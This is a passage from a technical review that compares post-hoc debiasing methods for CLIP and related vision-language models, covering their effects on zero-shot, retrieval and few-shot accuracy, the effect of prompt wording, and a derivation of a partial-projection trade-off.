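Losses were smaller on the two larger backbones, but joint removal also removed less bias there. It cut skew by more than half on ViT-B/16 but by only about 5% on ViT-L/14, so its tiny losses on ViT-L/14 are unimpressive. OpenAI never released a ViT-H/14 CLIP model, so the one tested must come from another group and have been trained on other data. Either its size or its training data could explain why Biased Prompts did so much less damage to it.

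Accuracy sometimes fell without any reduction in bias. CLIP-clip made ViT-B/32 worse on all three accuracy tests and almost doubled its skew on FairFace. The skew also rose on UTKFace, the dataset CLIP-clip had used to choose what to delete.

Age bias was harder to remove. On ViT-B/16, joint removal lowered age MaxSkew on UTKFace only from 0.421 to 0.414, and it reduced ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points and text-to-image recall by 0.9 points. CLIP-clip lowered the skew to 0.393 and lost 0.4 points on ImageNet and 1.0 point of recall. Biased Prompts raised the skew to 0.578 and lost 1.9 points on ImageNet.

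### Does retrieval lose more than classification?

With UTKFace as the training data, Zhang and colleagues tested three debiasing methods on four backbones for two attributes (gender and age), which gives 24 comparisons. Text-to-image Recall@5 fell by more points than ImageNet accuracy in 14 of them. This happened in six of eight comparisons for CLIP-clip and six of eight for joint removal, but only two of eight for Biased Prompts.

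These counts compare a strict score with a lenient one, since only Recall@5 gives credit when the correct answer ranks second to fifth. With ImageNet's top-five accuracy instead, the count is 16 of 24, with one tie. Biased Prompts is still the exception, with two of eight.

The exception may come from editing only the texts. Zero-shot classification ranks many edited texts against one image, so an edit that shifts some texts more than others can change their order. Image-to-text retrieval also ranks texts against one image, and Biased Prompts lost more there than in text-to-image retrieval in five of eight cases and equally in one. Joint removal, which edits both images and texts, lost more in text-to-image retrieval in seven of eight cases and equally in the other.

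An earlier comparison from Amazon gives a cleaner example of retrieval losing more. Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*, tested CLIP-clip, Prompt Array and a general method called fair PCA. Fair PCA looks for a projection P after which no linear function of the embedding correlates with the protected attribute. With two groups, this requires only that

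$$P\,(\mu_{\text{women}}-\mu_{\text{men}})=0$$

where each μ is the average embedding of one group's photos. The method therefore has to delete just one direction out of 512, the one that connects the two averages.

These are the results for gender on ViT-B/16, in per cent. Pascal VOC is a set of photos of people, animals, vehicles and household objects.

| Method | ImageNet | Car models | Pascal VOC | Flickr30K text-to-image Recall@5 |
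|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 63.8 | 65.6 | 85.7 | 55 |
| CLIP-clip, 112 numbers deleted | 55.4 | 59.7 | 76.6 | 42 |
| CLIP-clip, 256 numbers deleted | 40.3 | 50.2 | 67.9 | 31 |
| Prompt Array | 63.2 | 64.7 | 82.9 | 59 |
| Fair PCA | 63.8 | 65.3 | 85.6 | 51 |

Fair PCA left ImageNet accuracy unchanged but lowered recall by 4 points. Part of this drop is intended, because many captions mention gender, and Ali and colleagues remark that a reduction may even be desirable. Prompt Array's gain in recall reflects its training on Flickr30K. The version Ali and colleagues tested, which Berg and colleagues supplied, also reduced bias less than the other methods.

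The largest gap between the two kinds of task comes from Lian and colleagues, who compared their own method with earlier ones on ViT-L/14. They tested six of the earlier methods on retrieval: CLIP-clip, Prompt Array, the plain and calibrated versions of Biased Prompts, SFID and FairerCLIP. SFID trains a classifier to find the numbers in an embedding that reveal the attribute, then replaces them with neutral values. FairerCLIP trains a mapping that makes the embeddings less statistically dependent on the attribute.

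All six methods lowered recall considerably. Text-to-image Recall@5 fell from 83.8% to between 74.5% and 77.4% on COCO, and from 91.0% to between 84.4% and 87.9% on Flickr30K. Classification scores fell much less. Lian and colleagues had the model name the occupations of people in FACET and scored it by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes so that rare occupations count as much as common ones. Macro F1 fell from 70.8% to between 68.6% and 69.8% for the seven methods in that test.

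Only four of the methods went through both kinds of test on CLIP. The table shows how many points each lost, first on ViT-L/14 and then on ResNet-50, an older type of image encoder.

| Backbone and method | COCO Recall@5 | Flickr30K Recall@5 | FACET macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, SFID | 6.4 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| ViT-L/14, FairerCLIP | 7.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| ViT-L/14, Biased Prompts, plain | 9.3 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
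| ViT-L/14, Biased Prompts, calibrated | 8.6 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-50, SFID | 4.8 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-50, FairerCLIP | 5.6 | 3.3 | 8.5 |
| ResNet-50, Biased Prompts, plain | 7.2 | 3.6 | 11.4 |
| ResNet-50, Biased Prompts, calibrated | 6.7 | 3.6 | 9.6 |

On ResNet-50 the pattern reversed, and all four methods lowered classification scores more than retrieval scores. The same happened with BLIP, a 2022 image-text model that can also write captions. Its macro F1 on FACET fell by 7 to 10 points and its Recall@5 on COCO by 3 to 4. The BLIP results on Flickr30K contain an error. For three methods, Recall@10 is lower than Recall@5 (88.1% against 90.7% for the plain projection), which is impossible because the top ten results include the top five.

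Neither the number of people in the images nor the number of candidates explains the reversal. Every FACET image in this comparison shows a person, so the reversal can't be due to retrieval tests containing more people than classification tests. The model chose among only 18 occupations in FACET and among hundreds or thousands of images in retrieval, so the right answer should usually have had a larger lead in FACET. That could explain the ViT-L/14 results, but ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy with the same 18 occupations.

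Seven quite different methods all lost between 8 and 11 points on FACET with ResNet-50, but only 1 to 2.2 points with ViT-L/14. The similarity across methods suggests that much of the difference in losses comes from the model or from how the researchers set up the test. Retrieval is more likely to lose accuracy than classification, especially classification on ImageNet, but a good retrieval score doesn't guarantee that the model still classifies accurately.

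### Why the same method can cost nothing or six points

Two of the studies applied calibrated Biased Prompts to ViT-L/14 and measured text-to-image Recall@5 on Flickr30K. Recall stayed at 87.2% in the study by Zhang and colleagues but fell from 91.0% to 85.3% in the one by Lian and colleagues. CLIP-clip lowered recall by 2.0 points in the first study and 3.3 in the second.

The two teams tested the model on different queries and images. Zhang and colleagues used the common test set of 1,000 varied photos. Lian and colleagues used an automatic detector to select Flickr30K photos with exactly one person, kept only captions with a gendered word, and replaced that word with "person". This left 3,079 image-text pairs. For COCO, they started from a set with human labels for gender and skin tone and ended with 1,368 pairs.

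In such a pool, the correct picture for each caption competes with many other pictures of a single person, so it often scores only slightly higher than the others. Debiasing should have reduced accuracy less with neutral captions, because no query depended on gender. The larger losses therefore suggest that the edits removed other information about people, such as clothing or activities.

Pool size also affects the scores before any debiasing. With Flickr30K captions, the original ViT-B/16 had a Recall@5 of 85.5% in Zhang and colleagues' pool of 1,000 images, but about 55% in Ali and colleagues' pool of roughly 15,000. Lian and colleagues also used a small pool of COCO images, whereas many studies rank 5,000. Their starting score of 83.8% therefore doesn't show how well the model would search a large photo collection.

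A small pool distorts the measure of bias too. Lian and colleagues computed MaxSkew@1000 on COCO, where the top 1,000 results make up at least 73% of the pool. Even if all of a group's images ranked in the top 1,000, the group's share of those results could be at most 1.368 times its share of the pool, so MaxSkew cannot exceed ln 1.368 = 0.31. The original model scored 0.134. SFID lowered this only to 0.132 while losing 6.4 points of recall, and both versions of Biased Prompts raised it slightly. CLIP-clip had the lowest score of the six, 0.099, but lost 7.7 points of recall.

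The COCO test also covered two attributes, combining gender and skin tone into four groups, whereas the Flickr30K test used gender alone. Removing two attributes usually means removing more of the embedding, which could be one reason all six methods lost more recall on COCO.

Lian and colleagues blame training on close-up faces for the poor results of several methods on pictures of whole people in varied scenes. This may partly explain the results for SFID, Prompt Array and FairerCLIP. But it can't explain those for Biased Prompts, which uses no images and whose plain version lost the most recall on both datasets.

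The strength of the debiasing matters at least as much as the test data. Neither paper's main text states how many numbers CLIP-clip deleted from each embedding, but Zhang and colleagues apparently used a light setting. With FairFace labels, their version reduced the gender MaxSkew of ViT-B/16 from 0.218 to 0.103 and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points. That is close to what Berg and colleagues found after deleting 22 numbers. Ali and colleagues lost 8.4 points after deleting 112 numbers and 23.5 points after deleting 256.

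Debiasing at the same strength can reduce accuracy by different amounts. Like Ali and colleagues, Berg and colleagues used FairFace labels to delete 112 numbers from ViT-B/16's embeddings, but their ImageNet accuracy fell by only 3.5 points. Ali and colleagues used a single prompt template for the class names, and their model scored 63.8% before debiasing rather than 68.1%. The weaker prompts may have left the right class with a smaller lead over the others. The two teams may also have deleted different numbers because they estimated mutual information differently.

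Zhang and colleagues and Lian and colleagues ran the older methods themselves to compare them with their own new methods, which they had more reason to tune. Ali and colleagues proposed no new method, but two of them, Kleindessner and Russell, had helped develop fair PCA, which performed best on most tasks. This doesn't make the results wrong, but the accuracy loss reported for a competing method could be smaller with better settings.

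Agreement between papers can also be misleading, because they often copy earlier results. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) lists the same ImageNet and retrieval scores as Zhang and colleagues for CLIP-clip, Biased Prompts and joint removal, to the last decimal, so the two sets of scores count as one measurement.

### Does the best method depend on the model?

Al Sahili and colleagues had no method of their own in their comparison. They tested Biased Prompts, Prompt Array and Hirota and colleagues' SANER on several models, including OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP trained on LAION's public data. One test measured the relative gap between men and women in crime-related labels. These are the gaps on FairFace before and after Biased Prompts, for models trained on 400 million pairs:

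| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.19 | 0.11 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.23 | 1.09 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 2.18 | 0.12 |

Biased Prompts nearly eliminated the gap in the smaller CLIP model but made it almost five times as large in the bigger one. With OpenCLIP, the bigger model benefited instead. A developer therefore can't assume that a method will work on one model because it worked on another of the same size.

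Al Sahili and colleagues also conclude that the best method changes with the amount of training data. In their results for crime-related labels, at least, the best method for OpenCLIP depended more on the attribute than on the amount of data. For gender, they name Prompt Array as the best choice for models trained on 2 billion pairs, but Biased Prompts had the smallest gap in all four tests of those models, with an average of 0.40 against 1.32 for Prompt Array. For race, SANER had the smallest average gap with both 400 million and 2 billion pairs.

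Debiasing can also narrow the gap between groups while making the labels worse. Biased Prompts reduced the gender gap in the smaller CLIP model, but the share of all FairFace portraits given an unfounded crime-related label rose from 8% to 28%, with large increases for both men and women. The audit doesn't compare the debiased models on ImageNet or Recall@K, so it doesn't show which method best preserves general quality.

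The comparison by Al Sahili and colleagues also lacks results for Prompt Array and SANER on OpenAI's CLIP, to which they applied only Biased Prompts. They describe the model's weights as closed, which would rule out training the other two methods on it. But OpenAI released those weights, and Berg and colleagues trained Prompt Array on them.

The best choice depends on the task as well as the model. For image search, Ali and colleagues tried running two searches, such as "a photo of a female doctor" and "a photo of a male doctor", and taking half the results from each. In a test on pictures of nine professions, the difference between the shares of men and women among the correct results in the top 10 fell from 0.80 to 0.22, compared with 0.49 for fair PCA. Of the top 10 results, 99% still showed the right profession. Like reordering search results, this method doesn't change classification,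 so the bias there remains.

### Newer models are mostly missing

Most of this research still uses OpenAI's CLIP weights from 2021. The exceptions in these comparisons are the OpenCLIP models, BLIP and Zhang and colleagues' ViT-H/14. None of the four studies that compared several methods across models included SigLIP or SigLIP 2.

*Freeze and Reveal* (2025) tests debiasing on both CLIP and PaliGemma 2, which combines a SigLIP image encoder with a language model. It mainly measures the gap in a model's performance between men and women. In one test on CLIP, debiasing the image encoder alone closed this gap completely. This result helps locate the bias within the model, but it doesn't show how much ImageNet accuracy or recall a debiased SigLIP encoder would lose.

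Results for older models are a poor substitute for testing SigLIP 2. CLIP and OpenCLIP share an architecture and a loss function, yet Biased Prompts had opposite effects on their larger versions. SigLIP 2 differs from CLIP in much more than its training data. Its larger version also starts with little representation bias, so debiasing it might remove less and harm accuracy less, but only a test on that model could confirm this.

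## What is known about few-shot accuracy after debiasing?

Few-shot accuracy has been studied less than zero-shot accuracy or retrieval. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured it for models trained on balanced data and found that 10-shot accuracy rose by about half a point on average, but there seem to be no comparable scores for post-hoc methods. *DeAR* reports only zero-shot accuracy, while Zhang and colleagues and *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* report zero-shot accuracy and retrieval. Part of the answer can be derived algebraically, and the closest measurements come from linear classifiers trained on debiased embeddings with thousands of labels.

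### Three procedures called few-shot

The usual 10-shot test trains only a linear classifier on frozen image embeddings. For each class, the classifier learns a list of weights w and an intercept c, and picks the class with the highest w · x + c, where x is the image embedding.

Prompt learning also uses the text encoder. It replaces a hand-written template such as "a photo of a" with several trainable vectors in front of each class name. Training adjusts these vectors so that the labelled images match the right class, and leaves both encoders fixed.

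An adapter is a small network, often with just two layers, that changes the embeddings before the model compares an image with the class descriptions. Learned prompts and adapters of this kind use the text embeddings, so a debiasing method can affect them without affecting a linear classifier.

### What follows from the algebra

Biased Prompts and Prompt Array change only the text side. The image embeddings stay identical, so a linear few-shot classifier trained on them scores exactly the same before and after debiasing, provided that both tests use the same labelled images and random seed. An unchanged few-shot score therefore does not measure damage to the text embeddings. This limitation applies widely because most prompt-based methods against social bias work on the text side or on the alignment of text and images, according to the survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision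 Models* (2025).

Learned prompts lack this protection. If a projection P is applied after the text encoder, training can change a class embedding t, but Pt always has a zero component along the deleted direction. In the earlier example of the bride, the third number of every class embedding would stay at zero whatever the prompt. Training might still recover part of the lost accuracy by using another feature, such as the dress, to tell brides from guests.

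Edits to the image embeddings need a different argument. Suppose a method replaces each embedding x with z = Ax + b, where A is an invertible matrix, meaning that some other matrix A<sup>−1</sup> reverses its effect. Take any linear classifier for the original embeddings, with weights w and intercept c, and change it to

$$w' = (A^{-1})^{\top}w, \qquad c' = c - w'\cdot b$$

Then w′ · z + c′ equals w · x + c for every image. The edit changes the embeddings, but a classifier can still make the same decisions from them, and training with enough labels should find one about as accurate.

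DeAR is an example. It computes its correction with a single linear layer, so the whole edit is linear if the encoder has no final activation function. The edit is also invertible if the layer's output is always shorter than its input, and DeAR's training encourages this by penalising long corrections. A linear classifier with plenty of labels can then learn to compensate for the edit, so DeAR's zero-shot losses need not appear there. Zero-shot classification cannot compensate in this way, because DeAR changes the image embeddings but not the text embeddings they are compared with.

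The same formula applies if w is a classifier for gender. A new classifier trained after an invertible edit can therefore predict gender from the embeddings as easily as before. DeAR's correction is trained against a classifier that stays fixed, so that classifier's failure doesn't prove that the information is gone. *DeAR* supports its claim of removal partly with two-dimensional plots in which the groups overlap, but such groups can still be easy to separate in 512 dimensions.

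A projection that deletes directions from an embedding can't be undone. If two images' embeddings differ only along a deleted direction, they become identical, and no classifier can use them to tell the images apart. CLIP-clip also applies a projection, because it deletes individual numbers from the embedding. How much this lowers few-shot accuracy depends on whether the remaining numbers carry the same information, and that can only be determined by experiment.

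Neither argument applies to *FairerCLIP* (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024), which learns non-linear functions of the image and text embeddings that keep information about a chosen target, such as hair colour, and suppress information about sex. The objective does nothing to preserve the information a 10-shot test on bird species would need. The paper's finding that FairerCLIP works with little data is about the number of examples needed for debiasing, not how well a few-shot classifier performs on unrelated classes afterwards.

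### Why ten images per class may not be enough

Suppose an invertible edit shrinks one axis of the embedding to a tenth of its length. A classifier that gave this axis a weight of 1 now needs a weight of 10 to have the same effect. Few-shot classifiers usually use regularisation, which penalises large weights to prevent overfitting to the few examples. If the penalty is the square of the weight, it rises from 1 to 100. The gain in accuracy from using the axis can outweigh this penalty when there are thousands of labels, but it may not when there are ten per class, in which case the classifier makes little use of the axis.

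Shrinking an axis could also raise few-shot accuracy slightly if the axis carries information irrelevant to the task, such as gender when the task is to recognise birds. Because the edit changes the scale of the embeddings, a fair test requires tuning the penalty separately for the original and the debiased model.

Normalising an edited embedding to length 1 multiplies all its class scores by the same positive number. This leaves their order unchanged if the classifier has no intercepts and the edit adds no constant b. Otherwise the exact equivalence no longer holds, because the intercepts don't scale with the embedding.

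The labelled images can also reintroduce a stereotype. In the Waterbirds training data, 95% of the water birds appear against water, so ten random pictures of them have a 60% chance of including none on land (0.95<sup>10</sup>). In CelebA, more than 94% of the people with blond hair are women, so ten random blond examples include no man at least 54% of the time. A classifier trained on such a sample can easily learn to rely on the background or on gender. An invertible edit leaves that information available, so a model that looks unbiased in zero-shot tests may become biased again during few-shot training.

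Few-shot accuracy also depends on which images are drawn for training, since some sets of ten represent a class better than others. Suppose a model's 10-shot accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across draws. If the original and debiased models use separate draws, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, which is larger than many of the losses being measured. If both use the same images and their scores have a correlation of 0.9 across draws, that standard deviation falls to 0.9 points. Averaging over ten shared draws lowers it to about 0.3 points. The extra draws take little compute when the encoders are fixed, because the experimenter computes the embeddings once and retrains only the small classifier.

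### What a new classifier can still recover

In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained new linear classifiers on debiased FairFace embeddings from a ViT-B/32 model. They compared SFID, set to replace 100 numbers in each embedding, with their own method, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and deletes the direction that classifier relies on. Their method then adds back a constant, which doesn't affect a newly trained linear classifier with an intercept.

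The table shows how accurately the new classifiers identified each attribute, in per cent. Chance is about 50% for gender, 14% for race and 11% for age.

| Edit | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| SFID against gender | 94.0 | 71.3 | 59.9 |
| 5 directions deleted against gender | 67.7 | 71.5 | 60.1 |
| 10 directions deleted against gender | 59.3 | 71.5 | 59.8 |
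| 5 directions deleted against age | 94.0 | 69.6 | 30.0 |
| 10 directions deleted against age | 55.5 | 30.8 | 29.6 |

Replacing a fifth of the embedding barely reduced the accuracy of any classifier. SFID isn't invertible, but the other 412 numbers evidently held almost everything the classifiers needed. Zhao and colleagues also found that 37 of the 100 numbers most useful for gender were among the 100 most useful for race, compared with about 20 expected by chance. They warn that replacing these shared numbers damages both, but a retrained classifier lost only 0.1 to 0.2 points on race. A few-shot classifier may likewise lose less from CLIP-clip than zero-shot classification does, although it has far fewer labels than the retrained classifier for finding the surviving information.

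Deleting directions was much more effective against gender, and it left race and age intact. But the number of directions deleted is a poor measure of how thorough an edit is. Fair PCA deletes only one and leaves no linear correlation with gender in the data it was fitted to, whereas here gender could still be predicted with 59% accuracy after ten were deleted.

The results for age show that deleting too many directions can remove information about other attributes. Increasing the number of deleted directions from five to ten hardly changed how well a classifier could identify age, but it reduced accuracy on race by almost 39 points and on gender by more than 38. Retraining a linear classifier on those embeddings did not recover the lost information. These tests used full sets of labels and covered only attributes of faces, so they don't show how much 10-shot accuracy on ImageNet would fall.

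### Medical models with and without labels

The closest thing to a direct comparison of zero-shot and trained classifiers comes from Luo and colleagues (2024), who introduced FairCLIP, a method that fine-tunes CLIP on retinal scans and clinical notes to detect glaucoma. Besides the usual contrastive loss, it penalises differences between the similarity scores of one group of patients and those of all patients. The dataset has 10,000 scans, 7,000 of them for training. An unrelated debiasing method, *FairCLIP* (2022), has the same name.

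In *FairEnc*, Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026) tested FairCLIP and several related methods on ViT-B/16, both zero-shot and with a linear classifier on the image embeddings. They measured AUC, the chance that the model scores a random patient with glaucoma higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives 50%. The ± figures are standard deviations over three trials.

| Model and attribute | Zero-shot AUC | AUC with a linear classifier |
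|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no debiasing | 68.4 ± 0.9 | 73.7 ± 2.0 |
| FairCLIP, race | 66.5 ± 0.6 | 72.9 ± 2.9 |
| FairCLIP, gender | 64.4 ± 5.3 | 73.8 ± 0.6 |
| FairCLIP, ethnicity | 63.5 ± 3.5 | 74.0 ± 1.9 |
| FairCLIP, language | 64.7 ± 2.2 | 73.6 ± 1.3 |
| Robust FairCLIP, ethnicity | 67.3 ± 1.3 | 67.3 ± 2.5 |
| FairEnc, all four | 74.0 ± 3.0 | 75.6 ± 1.1 |

FairCLIP lowered zero-shot AUC by 3.6 points on average, but only by 0.1 points with a linear classifier. We would expect this pattern if debiasing mostly disturbs the match between images and texts and leaves the useful information in the image embeddings. The algebra of linear edits to finished embeddings doesn't guarantee this result, because FairCLIP fine-tunes the encoder instead.

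Training a classifier on labelled examples doesn't always recover the accuracy lost to debiasing. Robust FairCLIP, a variant that gives less weight to poorly matched image-text pairs, lost 1.2 points zero-shot and 6.4 with a linear classifier when it targeted ethnicity, so a small zero-shot loss doesn't guarantee a small few-shot loss. FairEnc, which trains on notes with the patient's demographic details removed or randomised, improved both scores, beating CLIP by 5.6 points zero-shot but only 2.0 when both had a trained classifier.

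The zero-shot losses agree with a replication. Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* that FairCLIP's AUC on ViT-B/16 was 3.8 to 5.9 points below that of ordinary fine-tuning, whereas Luo and colleagues had reported gains of 1.5 to 2.4 points. The original code used the test set to choose the best version of each model, while the replication used separate validation data. On ViT-L/14 the differences ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 1.6, with standard deviations of up to 4.

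Bakker and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CLIP and on BLIP-2, a later model that uses CLIP's image encoder, with and without ordinary fine-tuning. They didn't train any on FairCLIP, so they didn't test whether training on labels recovers any accuracy it had lost. Their results do show that much of the noise comes from fine-tuning. For CLIP with a ViT-L/14 backbone, the standard deviation of AUC between runs was 0.04 points without fine-tuning and 2.87 points with it. Repeating only the classifier training would therefore badly understate the uncertainty for methods that train the encoder. Three trials are also too few to rule out a loss of a point or two for FairCLIP with a linear classifier.

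Elhabebe and colleagues also tested the models on 1,158 colour retinal photographs from Egypt, training each classifier on about 930 images. FairCLIP again matched CLIP, at 75.1% each. FairEnc scored 71.7%, although it had been ahead on the scans. Its standard deviation was 3.5 points, so the size of that loss is uncertain. Even this smaller test is far from few-shot, because training on ten labelled images from each of the two classes would use only 20 images.

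### Debiased prompts and adapters

Research on debiased prompts and adapters mostly tests whether a model can learn one task without relying on a misleading feature. In *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tune a prompt to tell water birds from land birds, using captions in place of training images. GPT-4o wrote 1,000 short descriptions each of water birds, land birds, land and water. The researchers randomly combined these into 10,000 captions in which each kind of bird appears equally often with each background. The prompts name both a bird and a background. At test time, the model finds the best-matching combination and keeps only the bird as its answer.

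This avoids the problem of sampling ten water birds that are all on water. Yang and colleagues report higher accuracy on the worst-performing group than earlier methods that use no images, and results competitive with linear classifiers and adapters trained on real images. The method still needs some labelled images for validation, which they use to decide when to stop training.

Their tests cover birds and hair colour, the same tasks they tuned the prompts for. Debiasing and learning the task happen in a single step, so the results can't show how an already debiased model would perform on new classes. Measuring that for prompts or adapters would mean tuning them on the same few images twice, once with the original embeddings and once with the debiased ones.

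## Can debiasing leave accuracy intact, or even raise it?

Debiasing can raise accuracy on a task where the bias was causing mistakes, such as recognising blond hair on men. On unrelated tasks, reported gains can come from something other than debiasing, such as help from a larger model. A mathematical limit on how far an edit can move an embedding is too loose to prevent a model's scores from falling. Methods that leave most queries unchanged preserve accuracy better, and can keep the loss in object recognition close to zero.

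### Accuracy rises when the bias was causing mistakes

FairerCLIP and text-only training target the mistakes CLIP makes on blond men in CelebA and on water birds photographed on land in Waterbirds.

Write Z<sub>I</sub> and Z<sub>T</sub> for the image and text embeddings that FairerCLIP produces, Y for the class (such as hair colour) and S for the attribute to remove (such as sex). Training maximises

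$$\text{Dep}(Z_I,Y)+\text{Dep}(Z_T,Y)-\tau_I\,\text{Dep}(Z_I,S)-\tau_T\,\text{Dep}(Z_T,S)+\tau_z\,\text{Dep}(Z_I,Z_T)$$

Dep measures how strongly two variables depend on each other and is zero if they are independent. The terms with Y reward information about hair colour, the terms with S penalise information about sex, and the last term keeps images and texts aligned. If no labels are available, the method uses CLIP's predictions instead and updates those for hair colour after every round of training.

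Dehdashtian and colleagues tested FairerCLIP with and without labels, and Yang and colleagues tested text-only training, which tunes a prompt on generated captions. The table shows their results for ViT-L/14 as percentages.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 84.4 | 45.3 | 87.6 | 72.8 |
| Text-only training | 88.8 | 87.8 | 86.5 | 85.3 |
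| FairerCLIP, no labels | 85.1 | 78.1 | 88.0 | 86.1 |
| FairerCLIP, with labels | 92.2 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 85.2 |
| Ordinary linear classifier, with labels | 97.7 | 65.4 | 94.6 | 30.4 |

The three debiased versions raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 43 points. Average accuracy rose in five of six cases and fell by 1.1 points in the sixth, although the gains for FairerCLIP on CelebA are smaller than its variation between runs.

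Original CLIP is an easy baseline to beat for a method that trains on labels. An ordinary linear classifier trained on the same labels had higher average accuracy than FairerCLIP, by 5.5 points on Waterbirds and 6.8 on CelebA. This was partly because it relied on the background in Waterbirds and on gender in CelebA, which works for most pictures but fails badly for the worst group. A developer who was going to train a classifier anyway would therefore lose several points of average accuracy by choosing FairerCLIP for its fairness.

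Dehdashtian and colleagues measured the effect of debiasing on CelebA by comparing the full FairerCLIP method with a version trained with only the two terms for hair colour. Without labels, the full method raised worst-group accuracy from 75.0% to 86.1% and average accuracy from 87.7% to 88.8%. With labels, it raised worst-group accuracy from 72.2% to 86.7% but lowered average accuracy by half a point, from 89.8% to 89.3%.

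The result was similar for high cheekbones, which are correlated with sex in CelebA. Trained only to recognise cheekbones, the method was 83.8% accurate, but the share of people with high cheekbones it correctly identified differed by 6.4 points between men and women. The full method was also 83.8% accurate and reduced this difference to 0.005 points. This agrees with the earlier point that equal error rates, unlike equal rates of "yes", don't have to reduce accuracy when the groups really differ.

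These gains require enough training data. When Dehdashtian and colleagues used only 5% of the CelebA training images (about 8,100), worst-group accuracy was 73.9%, barely above the original model's 72.8%. Average accuracy was 84.2%, 3.4 points below the original model's. With 25% of the images, both accuracies were higher than the original model's.

Yang and colleagues also used text-only training to correct for three other attributes that mislead CLIP about hair colour. On ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy rose by 19.1 points for "chubby", 22.4 for wearing a hat and 9.8 for age, and average accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.9 points.

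### Better prompts can look like debiasing

A method that tunes a prompt for hair colour also makes the model better at recognising hair colour in general, which has nothing to do with bias. One of Yang and colleagues' experiments suggests that this matters. They pretended not to know that gender was the problem, and generated captions that balanced hair colour against some other attribute. These are the results for ResNet-50 on CelebA:

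| Attribute balanced in the captions | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 75.9% | 82.3% |
| Heavy makeup | 80.7% | 84.7% |
| Chubby | 83.9% | 86.7% |
| Age | 84.4% | 88.7% |
| Big nose | 85.0% | 88.5% |
| Gender | 86.7% | 88.4% |

Balancing hair colour against nose size produced most of the gain that came from balancing it against gender. The captions may have contained little correlation between hair colour and gender, so some debiasing could have happened by accident. But better prompts for hair colour could also explain much of the improvement.

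Prompt wording alone can have a larger effect than most debiasing methods. In *Cross-Modality Debiasing*, Pang, Hoang and Zhou (2024) tried several templates for "blond" and "not blond" on an unmodified ViT-B/32 model. With "a photo of [...]", average accuracy on CelebA was 49.6% and worst-group accuracy was 35.6%. With "a picture of [...] hair people", they were 87.3% and 75.0%.

Pang and colleagues' own method trains a small network to make image embeddings about equally similar to a prompt about men and a prompt about women, while keeping them close to the originals. With one prompt template, this raised the worst-group accuracy of ViT-L/14 from 64.5% to 79.7%, a gain of 15.2 points. But with a slightly different template, the unmodified model reached 76.1%, which reduces the gain to 3.6 points. Its average accuracy with that template was 85.4%, almost the same as the debiased model's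 85.9%.

Prompts may also explain some of the disagreement between papers. With ResNet-50, calibrated Biased Prompts had a worst-group accuracy of 82.2% on hair colour in the paper that introduced it, but 24.6% in a test by Pang and colleagues. A claim that debiasing improves accuracy is convincing only if the original model was tested with equally good prompts.

### A gain on one task doesn't carry over to others

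Neither Dehdashtian and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy or Recall@K. The version of FairerCLIP that classified hair colour couldn't have been tested on either. Its output has one fewer dimension than there are classes, so with two classes it reduces each embedding to a single number. The cosine similarity of two single numbers is 1 if they have the same sign and −1 otherwise, which is enough to separate blond from dark hair but not to rank a thousand images for a caption.

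Lian and colleagues must have used a longer output when they tested FairerCLIP on retrieval, where it lost recall. A user who needs both retrieval and hair colour classification could instead keep the original embeddings and apply FairerCLIP only for hair colour, without affecting other tasks.

The same goes for text-only training, which doesn't change the image embeddings. Its learned prompts contain the names of two hair colours or two kinds of bird, so they have no effect on a search for trams. Both methods show that debiasing can improve a classifier for a known task, but not that a general-purpose model can lose its stereotypes and stay as good at everything else.

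### Keeping part of the attribute

Lian and colleagues address that harder problem with a method that needs no training and edits both images and texts. They first ask the language model GPT-5 to write several versions of a prompt for each group, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a man doctor". They average the embeddings for each group and rescale the result to length 1. The difference between the two groups' averages is the attribute direction. With more than two groups, there are several directions.

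The method keeps some of each embedding's component along this direction instead of deleting all of it. Every embedding e has length 1. Let a be the length of its part along the attribute direction and b the length of the rest, so that a² + b² = 1. The edited embedding u keeps the directions of both parts but changes their lengths to α and √(1 − α²). Setting α = a leaves the embedding unchanged, while α = 0 gives a full projection.

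Two quantities then describe the trade-off:

$$L(\alpha)=\alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad V(\alpha)=1-a\alpha-b\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$$

L measures how much of the attribute remains, and V measures how far the edit moved the embedding, calculated as 1 minus the cosine similarity of u and e. As α falls from a to 0, L falls from a to 0 and V rises from 0 to 1 − b, so removing more of the attribute always moves the embedding further.

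To choose a compromise, Lian and colleagues divide each quantity by its maximum and make the larger of the two results as small as possible. Because one rises while the other falls, the best point is where they are equal:

$$\frac{\alpha}{a}=\frac{1-a\alpha-b\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}}{1-b}$$

With E = a + (1 − b)/a, this rearranges to b√(1 − α²) = 1 − Eα. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation,

$$(E^2+b^2)\,\alpha^2-2E\alpha+a^2=0$$

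and the root that lies in the allowed range is

$$\alpha^{*}=\frac{E-b\sqrt{E^2-a^2}}{E^2+b^2}$$

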